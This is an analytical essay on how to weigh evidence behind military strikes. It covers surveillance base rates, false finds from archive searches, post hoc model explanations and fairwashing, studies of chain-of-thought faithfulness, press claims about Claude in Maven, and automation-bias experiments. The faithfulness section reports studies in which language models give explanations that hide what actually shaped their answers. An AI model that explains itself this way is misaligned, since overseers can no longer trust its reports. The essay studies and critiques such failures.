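A flag from the better version has a likelihood ratio of 6,250 (0.5 divided by 0.00008), far stronger than anything Pollanen found in the courts. Whether that was enough depends on how many of the selectors belonged to couriers. Nobody has published that number, so the values in the left-hand column here are hypothetical.

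| Courier selectors among the 55 million | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged selector is a courier's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | about 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 50% |

NSA analysts improved these odds by looking only at the highest scores. Among the top 500 selectors, 21 were already under surveillance, whereas random selection would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It is decent evidence that the software picked out phones that interested the agency, but someone under surveillance is not necessarily a courier, and the status of the other 479 was unknown.

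The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, so his travel and calls could well resemble a courier's. A false alarm rate measured on random Pakistanis is much too low for a reporter who covers al-Qaeda. The slide also gives him a watch-list number, and The Intercept inferred from it that the government had suspected him before SKYNET scored him. If that suspicion was based on the same contacts and journeys as the score, the high score did little to confirm it.

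Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* summarises an Ars Technica investigation in which Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the training data. He objected that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the test was worthless if the NSA had trained and tested on the same records. The first objection is hard to answer, because a 50 per cent miss rate measured on seven couriers means finding three or four of them. On the second, the analysts did describe holding each courier back from training to test the software. The slides do not show whether they used the same random selectors to train the software and to measure its false alarms, which would make the published false-alarm rate too low. The analysts also added training examples but kept only selectors with "interesting" travel patterns, so they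 partly taught the software to find what they already considered suspicious.

Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether and how the NSA's results were used in targeting. According to the article, such analysis was more likely one of several sources that people weighed. It adds that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so even a correct flag would not settle the legal question.

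The slides do not show that any score led to a strike. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than the content of the calls, but he was not describing this program. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about it.

### Searching the archive afterwards

SKYNET's analysts at least had a false alarm rate, though a shaky one. An analyst who searches a dead man's stored calls and reports what she finds usually doesn't have one, and the rate for the whole search can be very high even if each recording is unlikely to mislead her.

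Suppose the archive holds n items about the man, and that each has a probability p of looking incriminating if he is innocent. Suppose also that the items are independent, so that one suspicious item makes another no more likely. A single item looks harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n of them look harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one looks incriminating is therefore

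1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) uses the same formula for the chance that a system screening n innocent people will flag at least one of them. Here, n is the number of recordings of one person.

If p is 0.001 and n is 2,000, one item in a thousand would look incriminating by accident. A search of all 2,000 items would still find at least one such item on an innocent man about 86 per cent of the time. If an army killed 100 innocent men and searched an archive of this size for each, it could expect to find apparently incriminating material on about 86 of them.

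Suppose the evidence at the time gave the man a 10 per cent chance of being a member. Suppose also, most favourably to the army, that a real member's archive always contains something incriminating. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.86, or about 1.16. The odds move from 1:9 to 1.16:9, and the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. The recording the spokesperson plays is real, but it is very weak evidence that the man was a member.

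The size of the archive makes a large difference. This table keeps the same assumptions and changes only n.

| Items searched | Chance of a find on an innocent man | Highest probability of membership after a find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 54% |
| 500 | 39% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 11% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

A match is stronger evidence when the officer chooses a single check before approving the strike, such as whether the man phoned a particular arms dealer on the day of a known delivery. If an innocent man again has a 0.001 chance of a match, but this time only half of real members would match, the likelihood ratio is 500. A match then raises the probability that the man is a member from 10 per cent to about 98 per cent, and no match lowers it to about 5 per cent. The officer's check could have weakened the case for the strike, whereas the analyst with 2,000 recordings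 was likely to find a match whoever the man was.

Vague criteria have much the same effect as a large archive. Pollanen's 2025 paper describes a hypothetical system that checks people against 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 attributes specified beforehand is about 3 in 10³⁵. The chance of matching any 15 of the 1,000 is about 1 in 4,400, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. Even an honest analyst who decides what counts as suspicious as she reads is closer to using the "any 15" rule.

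Heavier surveillance of a person also gives a searcher more material that could match. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have equal numbers of innocent residents, but each attribute is four times as likely to match in the first as in the second. The first gets about 23 times as many false alerts. Similarly, an agency is more likely to find a false match for a man whose calls it has recorded for years than for a man it barely knew.

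The independence assumption is unrealistic because messages in one conversation tend to look harmless or suspicious together, and relaxing it helps the army's case. If the 2,000 items came from 200 conversations, each wholly harmless or wholly suspicious, there would be only 200 independent chances of a false find. The probability of finding something on an innocent man would drop from 86 per cent to 18 per cent, and a find could raise the 10 per cent to as much as 38 per cent. If each person's error rate stays the same, positive dependence between people makes at least one false alert less likely, not more likely as Pollanen claims, because the false alerts bunch together.

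The calculation also considers only whether the army found something suspicious, not how much it found. An army that found ten suspicious items could reasonably object, because an innocent man would have two on average and would reach ten only about once in 20,000 cases. But that figure assumes the items are independent, and if they are all phone calls, one misunderstood friendship could account for all ten.

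### Specific finds and the DNA dispute

Some evidence is strong even if it comes from a huge search. Forensic statisticians have argued about whether a search weakens a match since police began running crime-scene DNA through databases of profiles. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) describes the two camps. In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended dividing the likelihood ratio by the number of profiles in the database. Most Bayesian statisticians reply that the search slightly strengthens the match, because it rules out everyone else in the database.

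The formula in *Forensic Identification* (2012) supports the Bayesian reply. Suppose a database holds 1 million people from a population of 10 million, and a random person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the profile. Everyone is equally likely to be the source before the search, which finds exactly one match in the database. The only other possible sources are the 9 million people outside the database, and the expected number of chance matches among them is 0.009. The probability that the matched person is the source is therefore about 99 per cent.

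Dividing the likelihood ratio by the size of the database gives the same answer if one keeps track of which hypothesis is being tested. The ratio drops from a billion to 1,000, but it now concerns whether anyone in the database is the source, which had prior odds of 1 to 9. The resulting probability is again about 99 per cent.

An army cannot apply this argument directly to a dead man's calls. Each of a million profiles that fail to match rules out another suspect, but 1,999 recordings with nothing incriminating in them rule out nobody and are, if anything, slight evidence in the man's favour. The importance of specificity does carry over. Suppose the analyst finds a call in which the man gives the time and place of an ambush the day before it happens. Suppose also that each item in an innocent man's archive has a one in 10 million chance of being such a call, and that only one member in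 20 would leave such a recording. Even after a search of 2,000 items, the likelihood ratio is about 250, which raises the probability that he was a member from 10 per cent to about 97 per cent.

When a find is this specific, coincidence is less of a worry than a misidentified speaker, a bad translation or a forged recording. If such problems produced a call like this for just one innocent man in 500, the probability would fall from 97 per cent to about 72 per cent. Membership lists and other documents, such as those Israel has released about journalists its forces killed, can also be very specific, but their value as evidence depends on their provenance.

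### Corroboration

Weak evidence can still be a useful lead. If the recording mentions rifles in a certain garage, investigators can search the garage. Because they specified this check in advance, finding rifles there would be strong evidence that the analyst had understood the call correctly.

An informant could also help if he is independent of the archive. Suppose he would name 20 per cent of members and 1 per cent of innocent men. His word then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and together with the find from the 2,000 items it raises the man's probability of membership to about 72 per cent. Without the find it would have been 69 per cent, so nearly all the increase comes from the informant. If an analyst had first told him whom she suspected, or if he had heard the same rumour that led to the recording, his word would be weaker evidence than the ratio of 20 implies.

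### What an army has to disclose

A reader cannot do any of these calculations from a recording alone. The army would have to disclose how many items its analysts searched and over what period, including abandoned searches. It would also have to disclose the search terms, the definition of "incriminating", and the date each was set. Without those details, "We found a call about weapons" may mean that an analyst looked for weapons, or that she looked for anything at all and happened to find this.

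Analysts can also estimate the chance of a false find directly, without assuming independence, by running the same search on the archives of comparable people whom nobody suspects. Ideally, the person reading the archives would not know which one belongs to the dead man. If 80 of 100 such archives produced something just as damning, the recording would provide almost no evidence of membership. Bulk surveillance makes this comparison possible, but it would mean searching the private calls of still more people.

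Finally, the army would have to release any evidence against membership. In the invented example, the archive might have contained both the call about rifles and the man's complaint that the group was extorting money from his bakery. Suppose 5 per cent of members and 25 per cent of innocent men would leave a complaint like that. If the call about rifles is the kind of item that a search of 2,000 would ordinarily turn up, it raises the man's probability of membership from 10 per cent to 11, and adding the complaint lowers it to between 2 and 3 per cent. A spokesperson who played only the call would be presenting the archive as evidence that the man was a member, although the two items together make that less likely.

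## Experiments on models: whether an explanation reports how the output was reached

An army that cites a man's score of 87 can expect to be asked why he scored 87, and software can generate an answer. In machine learning, a post hoc explanation is one that a second procedure generates after the first system has given its output. The explanation may misdescribe how the system reached the score even when the score is accurate. Researchers can test for this by running the model again with one fact changed, which they cannot do with an officer's decision.

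### How a local surrogate works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one of the best-known procedures, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME does not look inside the system. It builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the system for cases close to the one in question. To explain the man's score, it would:

1. create several thousand variants of his record, with more or fewer SIM changes, nights away from home and so on;
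2. run each variant through the system and note the score;
3. give more weight to the variants that most resemble his real record;
4. fit a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features;
5. present the features that contribute most as the reasons for his score.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original system, π is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted variants, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

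Whoever runs LIME chooses how far the variants may differ from the real record, and that choice can change the explanation. Suppose the system starts everyone at 20 points, adds 5 for each SIM change in the past month, and adds 47 for anyone who spent at least eight nights away from home. The man changed SIM cards four times and spent nine nights away, so he scores 87. If the variants differ from his record by at most one night, they all have eight to ten nights away, so the number of nights doesn't affect their scores. LIME then attributes his score to the SIM changes. If the variants are spread evenly between four and fourteen nights, the best-fitting formula adds about 6 points per night, so his nine nights away count for more than his four SIM changes.

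Both formulas fit the variants behind them reasonably well, but neither contains the eight-night threshold, which gave the man more than half his points. A third explanation, that he would have scored only 40 with two fewer nights away, is also true. An army could publish whichever of the three sounded most like evidence against him, though none of them shows that sleeping away from home is a good sign of membership.

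### Rudin's objection and fairwashing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should not rely on such explanations where lives or liberty are at stake. Rudin pointed out that if an explanation always matched the black box, a system whose workings are secret or too complicated for a person to follow, it could replace the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader does not know which. She also showed that software which highlights the important parts of a photograph can highlight much the same areas to explain the label "husky" as to explain the label "flute" for the same picture.

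Rudin wanted developers to build systems that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. Her claim that these are often as accurate as black boxes applied mainly to data arranged in tables of meaningful features. The phone records that the NSA's SKYNET program scored were roughly of this kind. Her advice is harder to follow for raw video or recorded speech. A readable rule can still be bad, but an officer can see what it is before relying on it.

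Because many explanations can fit the same decisions, someone can also search for the most respectable one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues describe software that does this in *Fairwashing* (2019). They trained black-box models on census data about income and on American data about reoffending, and the models treated some groups worse than others. Their program then generated many short rule lists and scored each on how closely it agreed with the black box and how equally it treated the groups. Some lists agreed closely with the unfair model but looked considerably fairer. The researchers could do the same for a single decision, so a person who asked why the model had turned him down might receive an acceptable rule that the model had never used.

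A high rate of agreement is even less reassuring when a system flags few people. Suppose a system flags 1,000 of 20,000 men, mostly because of where they live. The army publishes a rule about contact with known fighters, which agrees with the system on 97 per cent of the men. A rule that flagged nobody would agree on 95 per cent. If the published rule also flags 1,000 men, it disagrees with the system on 600, of whom 300 are flagged only by the rule and 300 only by the system. The rule therefore does not account for three in ten of the men the system flagged, and the man whose death the army is explaining may be one of them.

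An auditor with access to the system could expose the substitution by changing only the address in a man's record and running the system again, but a reader who has only the published rule could not do this.

### Models that write their own reasons

Language models can write explanations of their own answers. They generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasoning written before an answer can affect it, while reasons written afterward cannot have produced it. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and they call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

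Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reflect how they reached their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of reasoning task and added something that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

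They also described two people without saying which had done something wrong, added weak evidence about each, and then swapped the evidence. In some pairs the model chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, and each time it wrote an explanation that made the evidence seem to favour that choice. Either explanation might have seemed sensible on its own, so a reader needed both to see the problem.

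These models are now old, and newer "reasoning models" write much longer chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of them. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Claude's chains of thought tended to be longer when they left the hint out, so length is a poor sign that a chain of thought reports what influenced the answer.

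In a targeting office, a hint might be a note in the file saying that a senior officer is sure the target is a commander. A model could base its conclusion on that note, then write a two-page explanation about phone records without mentioning the note. To test for this, staff could run the model on the same file without the note, and again with a note expressing the opposite view.

Later results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, reviews several of them and notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to intelligence files. One test, by Chua and Evans (2025), found that reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. R1 described the hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning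 training. But as *Lie to Me* points out, the test used only one set of questions and one type of hint, a suggested answer. The paper also cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer a user sees. An army that saves only the answer may therefore be discarding the better evidence.

Other researchers have cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted a mistake or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

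*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the way most of the hint experiments measure faithfulness, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. It also warns that checking for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. The experiments used small Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen answer other than the model's original one.

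An explanation that omits an influence is not necessarily false. A hint might change which facts a model considers, and the model might then reason from those facts exactly as it describes. But an investigator who wants to know why an army killed someone still needs the omitted fact. If the senior officer's note settled the conclusion, an account that leaves it out doesn't show the officer's role, even if the rest is accurate.

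### The claim that Claude drafted legal justifications

In March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Military Times reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System was using Claude to rank targets, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way". The article gives no source for this.

The Guardian had earlier made a more limited claim. According to The Decoder, it reported that Palantir's system used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. It attributed this reasoning to the system as a whole, not to Claude by name. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) says the system provides a "preliminary legal justification", and a column in Rudaw, citing The Week, says Maven can use legal reasoning to assess the grounds for a strike.

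Military Times may have had its own source, but its sentence differs from the Guardian's in that it names Claude, covers every strike and describes a justification rather than an evaluation. The last difference matters most, because an evaluation can conclude that a strike would be illegal.

Officials have confirmed much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told reporters that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and that humans would always make the final decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, said in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Central Command had not named the system, but that her own reporting established that it was Maven and included Claude. An NPR interview transcript copied in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes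 Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* describes Claude as speeding up processes that need sign-off. Legal review is one such process, so this description is consistent with the claim about legal drafting but does not establish it.

Other accounts of Claude's work in Maven do not mention legal justifications. CSIS describes language models that answer analysts' questions and find patterns in data, and the only legal work it mentions concerns rules on sharing intelligence with allies. But it also describes tools for analysing uploaded documents and building new functions, which a unit could probably use to draft a legal memo. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that military lawyers scrutinise the target list. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes a process in which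 a lawyer advises the commander and Claude does not directly recommend targets. Forecast International concedes that its picture of Maven's structure is "somewhat speculative".

Nobody quoted in these reports specifically denies that Claude drafted legal texts. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up lists of targets, which is a different task. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models, so even a denial from Anthropic would be weak evidence. The Pentagon, Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment for a Reuters report by Jeans and Stone about replacing Claude in Maven.

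Asking Claude does not help either, because a public copy of the model has no access to classified logs, so its statements about the war are not first-hand evidence. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* describes a chatbot that professed regret for helping to select targets but mixed them up. Reporting supports the claim that Maven included Claude, but the claim that Claude wrote a legal justification for each strike remains unconfirmed.

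### Drafts before approval and texts written afterwards

If Claude did draft such texts, their value would depend on when it wrote them and what a reviewer could still do. A reviewer who receives a draft before approval can ask for missing intelligence, correct the legal reasoning or refuse the strike. If the draft claims that the man met a weapons dealer on Tuesday, she can check where his phone was that day. An error found after the strike can still embarrass the army, but by then it is too late to save the man.

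Asking a model for "the legal justification" of a completed strike also gives it a conclusion to support, much as the hints did in the experiments. If the request includes material from a later search, the model can combine it with the original intelligence into one seamless argument that omits when each piece of evidence was obtained.

A document's form alone is a poor guide to when it was written. After an attack on an alleged drug-smuggling boat killed eleven people in September 2025, former US military lawyers wrote a pre-strike legal review for Just Security. They labeled the review hypothetical and meant it to illustrate the advice a commander should have received. With the label removed and an earlier date added, it could pass for advice given before the attack.

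An early timestamp doesn't show that a justification influenced the decision either, because the text may have been written before approval but after the officer had decided. An officer may decide at 09:00, request a justification at 09:01 and approve the strike at 09:02. To find out whether the drafting step could have stopped a strike, an investigator should ask how often it produced an unfavourable answer and what happened then. Suppose a system writes a favourable draft for every lawful proposal and for 95 per cent of unlawful ones. The likelihood ratio of a favourable draft is about 1.05, so it is very weak evidence that a strike was lawful.

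Language models can produce unfavourable answers. Wilkins reported in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI* that after the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a chatbot for its staff, a user described an order to kill two survivors of a boat strike, and the chatbot called it an "unambiguously illegal order". The answer still depended on the description, and the chatbot might have answered differently if the user had left out that the two people were survivors.

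A fluent draft may also make the reviewer less careful. The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, warns that language models can make false or misleading analysis sound persuasive, and that relying on AI to select or justify targets can lead to errors even when humans make the final decision. A draft is most useful if it lists its sources and the evidence against the strike, so the reviewer can check more than the quality of the argument.

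### Human reasons are also reconstructed

Defenders of these systems can reply that people do not reliably report their own reasoning either. In experiments on choice blindness, people give reasons for choices they did not make. An officer who writes a report the next morning may sincerely describe a more orderly decision than the one he made.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) also challenge the idea that a good decision must come with a full account of how someone reached it. They argue that good military judgement often comes from trained intuition and experience, and that nobody can reduce it to rules. An experienced officer may notice that something is wrong with a target before he can say what. Investigators who rejected every decision that its maker could not fully explain would reject some of the best ones.

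This reply is a good reason not to demand a perfect record of a model's computation. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, and an investigator can similarly check a logged explanation even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. If the explanation is that the man called a known dealer twice on 3 May, she can look for the two calls, check whose number it was and decide whether the calls support the conclusion.

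But checking an explanation's claims does not reveal what it left out. Both calls may be real even if the model reached its conclusion because of the senior officer's note. To test whether the note mattered, she has to run the system again without it, which is possible only if the army has logged the model version and the inputs. This is one advantage a model has over an officer as a source of evidence, since an officer cannot forget the note and decide again. If the conclusion changes, the two calls were not enough to produce it, however convincing they seem in the explanation.

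## Experiments on people who follow machine advice or judge a decision afterwards

Researchers can put the same decision to hundreds of people and vary what a machine recommends, which they cannot do with a real officer's decision. They can also ask people to judge a past decision and tell only some of them how it turned out. Comparing the groups shows how much the advice, or knowing the outcome, changed people's answers on average.

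### Cadets, civilians and ten aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public. Participants had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten rounds that counted, they had seven or ten seconds to decide, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

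After answering, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation, and their first answer was final.

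Two of the three researchers had designed the task for an earlier study. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave it to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most. Their model puts the chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice at 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the figures show how willing people were to follow the AI, not how often following it was a mistake. Three-quarters of participants also scored below about 0.31 on the index of AI knowledge and experience, which runs from 0 to 1, so the estimate for people who know a lot about AI depends on relatively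 few of them.

The researchers compared the cadets with everyone in the earlier study who was 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
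| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper does not explain why its tables and text give different switching rates. The most likely reason is that the rates were calculated from different numbers of rounds. For the public, the text gives 12.1 per cent for AI advice and 11.1 per cent for human advice, which add up to the 23 per cent in the table. That would happen if the researchers divided the switches in each condition by all the rounds with advice instead of only the rounds in that condition. The cadets' 6.5 and 6.1 per cent add up to 12.6, which is close to 14 but does not match it, so there may be another difference too. The 9,000 adults in the earlier study also switched 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that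 the higher figures are the real rates. On either set of figures, the cadets switched about three-fifths as often as the public.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often people gave way to wrong advice, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this error. A model restricted to rounds with wrong advice gives 18.2 per cent for the public (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for the cadets (4.4 to 12.1). The intervals do not overlap, and the model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

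Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, the tendency to reject a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. This error can also cause deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had a computer system that correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

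The researchers' own figures for aversion are much less informative than their figures for automation bias. They counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The public's 45.1 per cent is based on 1,592 rounds, about the number expected if it covered all the easier rounds with AI advice. The AI would have been right in about half of those, so the public would have "rejected" right advice about nine times in ten. That is believable only if the count includes people who had no need to switch because they had already given the right answer. A proper measure would cover only people whose first answer was wrong when the AI was right, and the paper does not report one. The researchers concede that people might have kept an answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

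This weakens their conclusion that the cadets had better calibrated trust in AI. A participant who ignored all advice would never follow a wrong recommendation and so would score perfectly on that measure, but would also miss every chance to correct a mistake. The cadets followed bad advice less often, but it remains unclear whether they were also good at accepting help when they needed it.

The cadets may have needed less advice. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, when guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. People who have just learned that they do no better than chance have good reason to listen to someone else. The model adjusts for practice scores, so this is less likely to explain the whole gap, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

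The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots were already familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but less obviously true of people's readiness to believe an AI. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in war, and the researchers think this training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

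The description of the adviser also affected the cadets. According to the text, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers treat this as a sign of good judgement, and it is sensible to follow a tested system more readily if the description is true. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who hears that a system has passed its tests is in much the same position as these cadets. Unless he can see the results, his trust is justified only if the assurance is reliable.

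### A robot that disagreed at random

Participants deferred to the machine's advice far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran two experiments, one with 135 people in a university laboratory and one with 423 Americans online. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to treat the simulation as seriously as they could.

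Each of the 12 rounds had these steps:

1. Eight aerial photographs flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, half of them with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians.
2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. It disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of who was right.
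4. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. They did not know that its advice was random, and were not told during the task whether they had identified a target correctly.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. They almost always kept their answer when it agreed. Accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent for answers after a disagreement in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Participants were more willing to reverse an answer of "enemy" than one of "civilian", which suggests that they took the prospect of killing people seriously, even in a simulation.

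The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that two-thirds of subjects let the AI influence them, but the figure is the share of disagreements in which subjects gave way to the AI. Every participant could have given way in four disagreements out of six, or two-thirds of participants could have given way every time and the rest never.

People's confidence also rose by about 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100 when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer who says afterwards that he was confident because the system reached the same conclusion may be describing his state of mind accurately, but an investigator can't judge from his confidence whether the system's agreement was good evidence.

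### Why the two results differ

Part of the gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals as a share of disagreements, while Kahn and colleagues report switches as a share of all rounds with advice. An adviser that is right at random half the time will agree with about half of anyone's answers, however good they are. If people hardly ever abandon an answer that the adviser supports, counting only disagreements roughly doubles Kahn's rates, to about 46 per cent for the public and 28 per cent for the cadets. The public's rate is then not far below the 58 per cent in Holbrook's laboratory.

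Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. A participant who doubted the advice about an aircraft could compare its wings with a guide, at least in the easier rounds. In Holbrook's task, participants had to rely on their memory of something shown for less than a second. Those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66, compared with about 49 for those who changed them. Most versions of the robot also responded to participants and could thank them for changing their minds.

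Giving way to it was not necessarily foolish, given what participants knew. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 on average. If that is read loosely as a 55 per cent chance of being right, and a participant expected the robot to be right 70 per cent of the time, then after a disagreement the chance that the robot was right was

(0.70 × 0.45) ÷ (0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55) ≈ 0.66

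Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty. But a perfect robot would disagree 45 per cent of the time with someone who was right 55 per cent of the time, and a robot that guessed would disagree 50 per cent of the time. Twelve rounds are too few to tell those rates apart. People in the laboratory were right 72 per cent of the time, so a perfect robot would have disagreed with them in only 28 per cent of rounds, but without feedback they could not know how accurate they were.

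The participants therefore trusted the robot more than it deserved and had no way to find this out. An army, by contrast, can test a system before using it and tell officers the error rate. An officer who defers to a system of unknown accuracy when the army could have tested it has a weaker excuse than Holbrook's students, and the people who withheld the test results or never ordered a test have no excuse.

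Attitudes to AI may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Holbrook's participants reversed their decisions more often if they thought the robot was intelligent. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces in which people with a positive view of AI appeared more likely to be misled by it. Kahn and colleagues, however, found that neither attitudes to AI nor knowledge of it predicted who followed wrong advice once they controlled for whether the participant was a cadet.

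### From the experiment to the targeting office

No published experiment has observed operators choosing targets in combat. Researchers assigned the machine advice at random, so their experiments show that such advice can worsen people's answers, including answers about whom to kill. The experiments do not estimate how often this happens in a particular army or show that it happened in a particular strike. An investigator who finds that an officer approved a mistaken nomination still needs evidence that the officer would have refused it without the machine's advice.

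The experiments probably make people look more independent than they would be in a targeting office. All the participants gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. When software nominates a target, the officer usually sees the nomination first and may never form a separate view. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system get 200 targets right has more reason to relax than a cadet who has worked with an unfamiliar adviser for ten rounds.

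Other differences point the other way. A real officer may have days to decide, colleagues to consult and intelligence independent of the score. He can also learn from his mistakes if someone investigates them and tells him.

About half of Holbrook's targets were enemies, so a participant who just guessed "enemy" would often have been right. Real targets are much rarer when software searches a whole city, and neither experiment tested whether officers allow for this. The experiments also didn't test errors of omission, such as failing to notice a child on a video feed because the software gave no alert.

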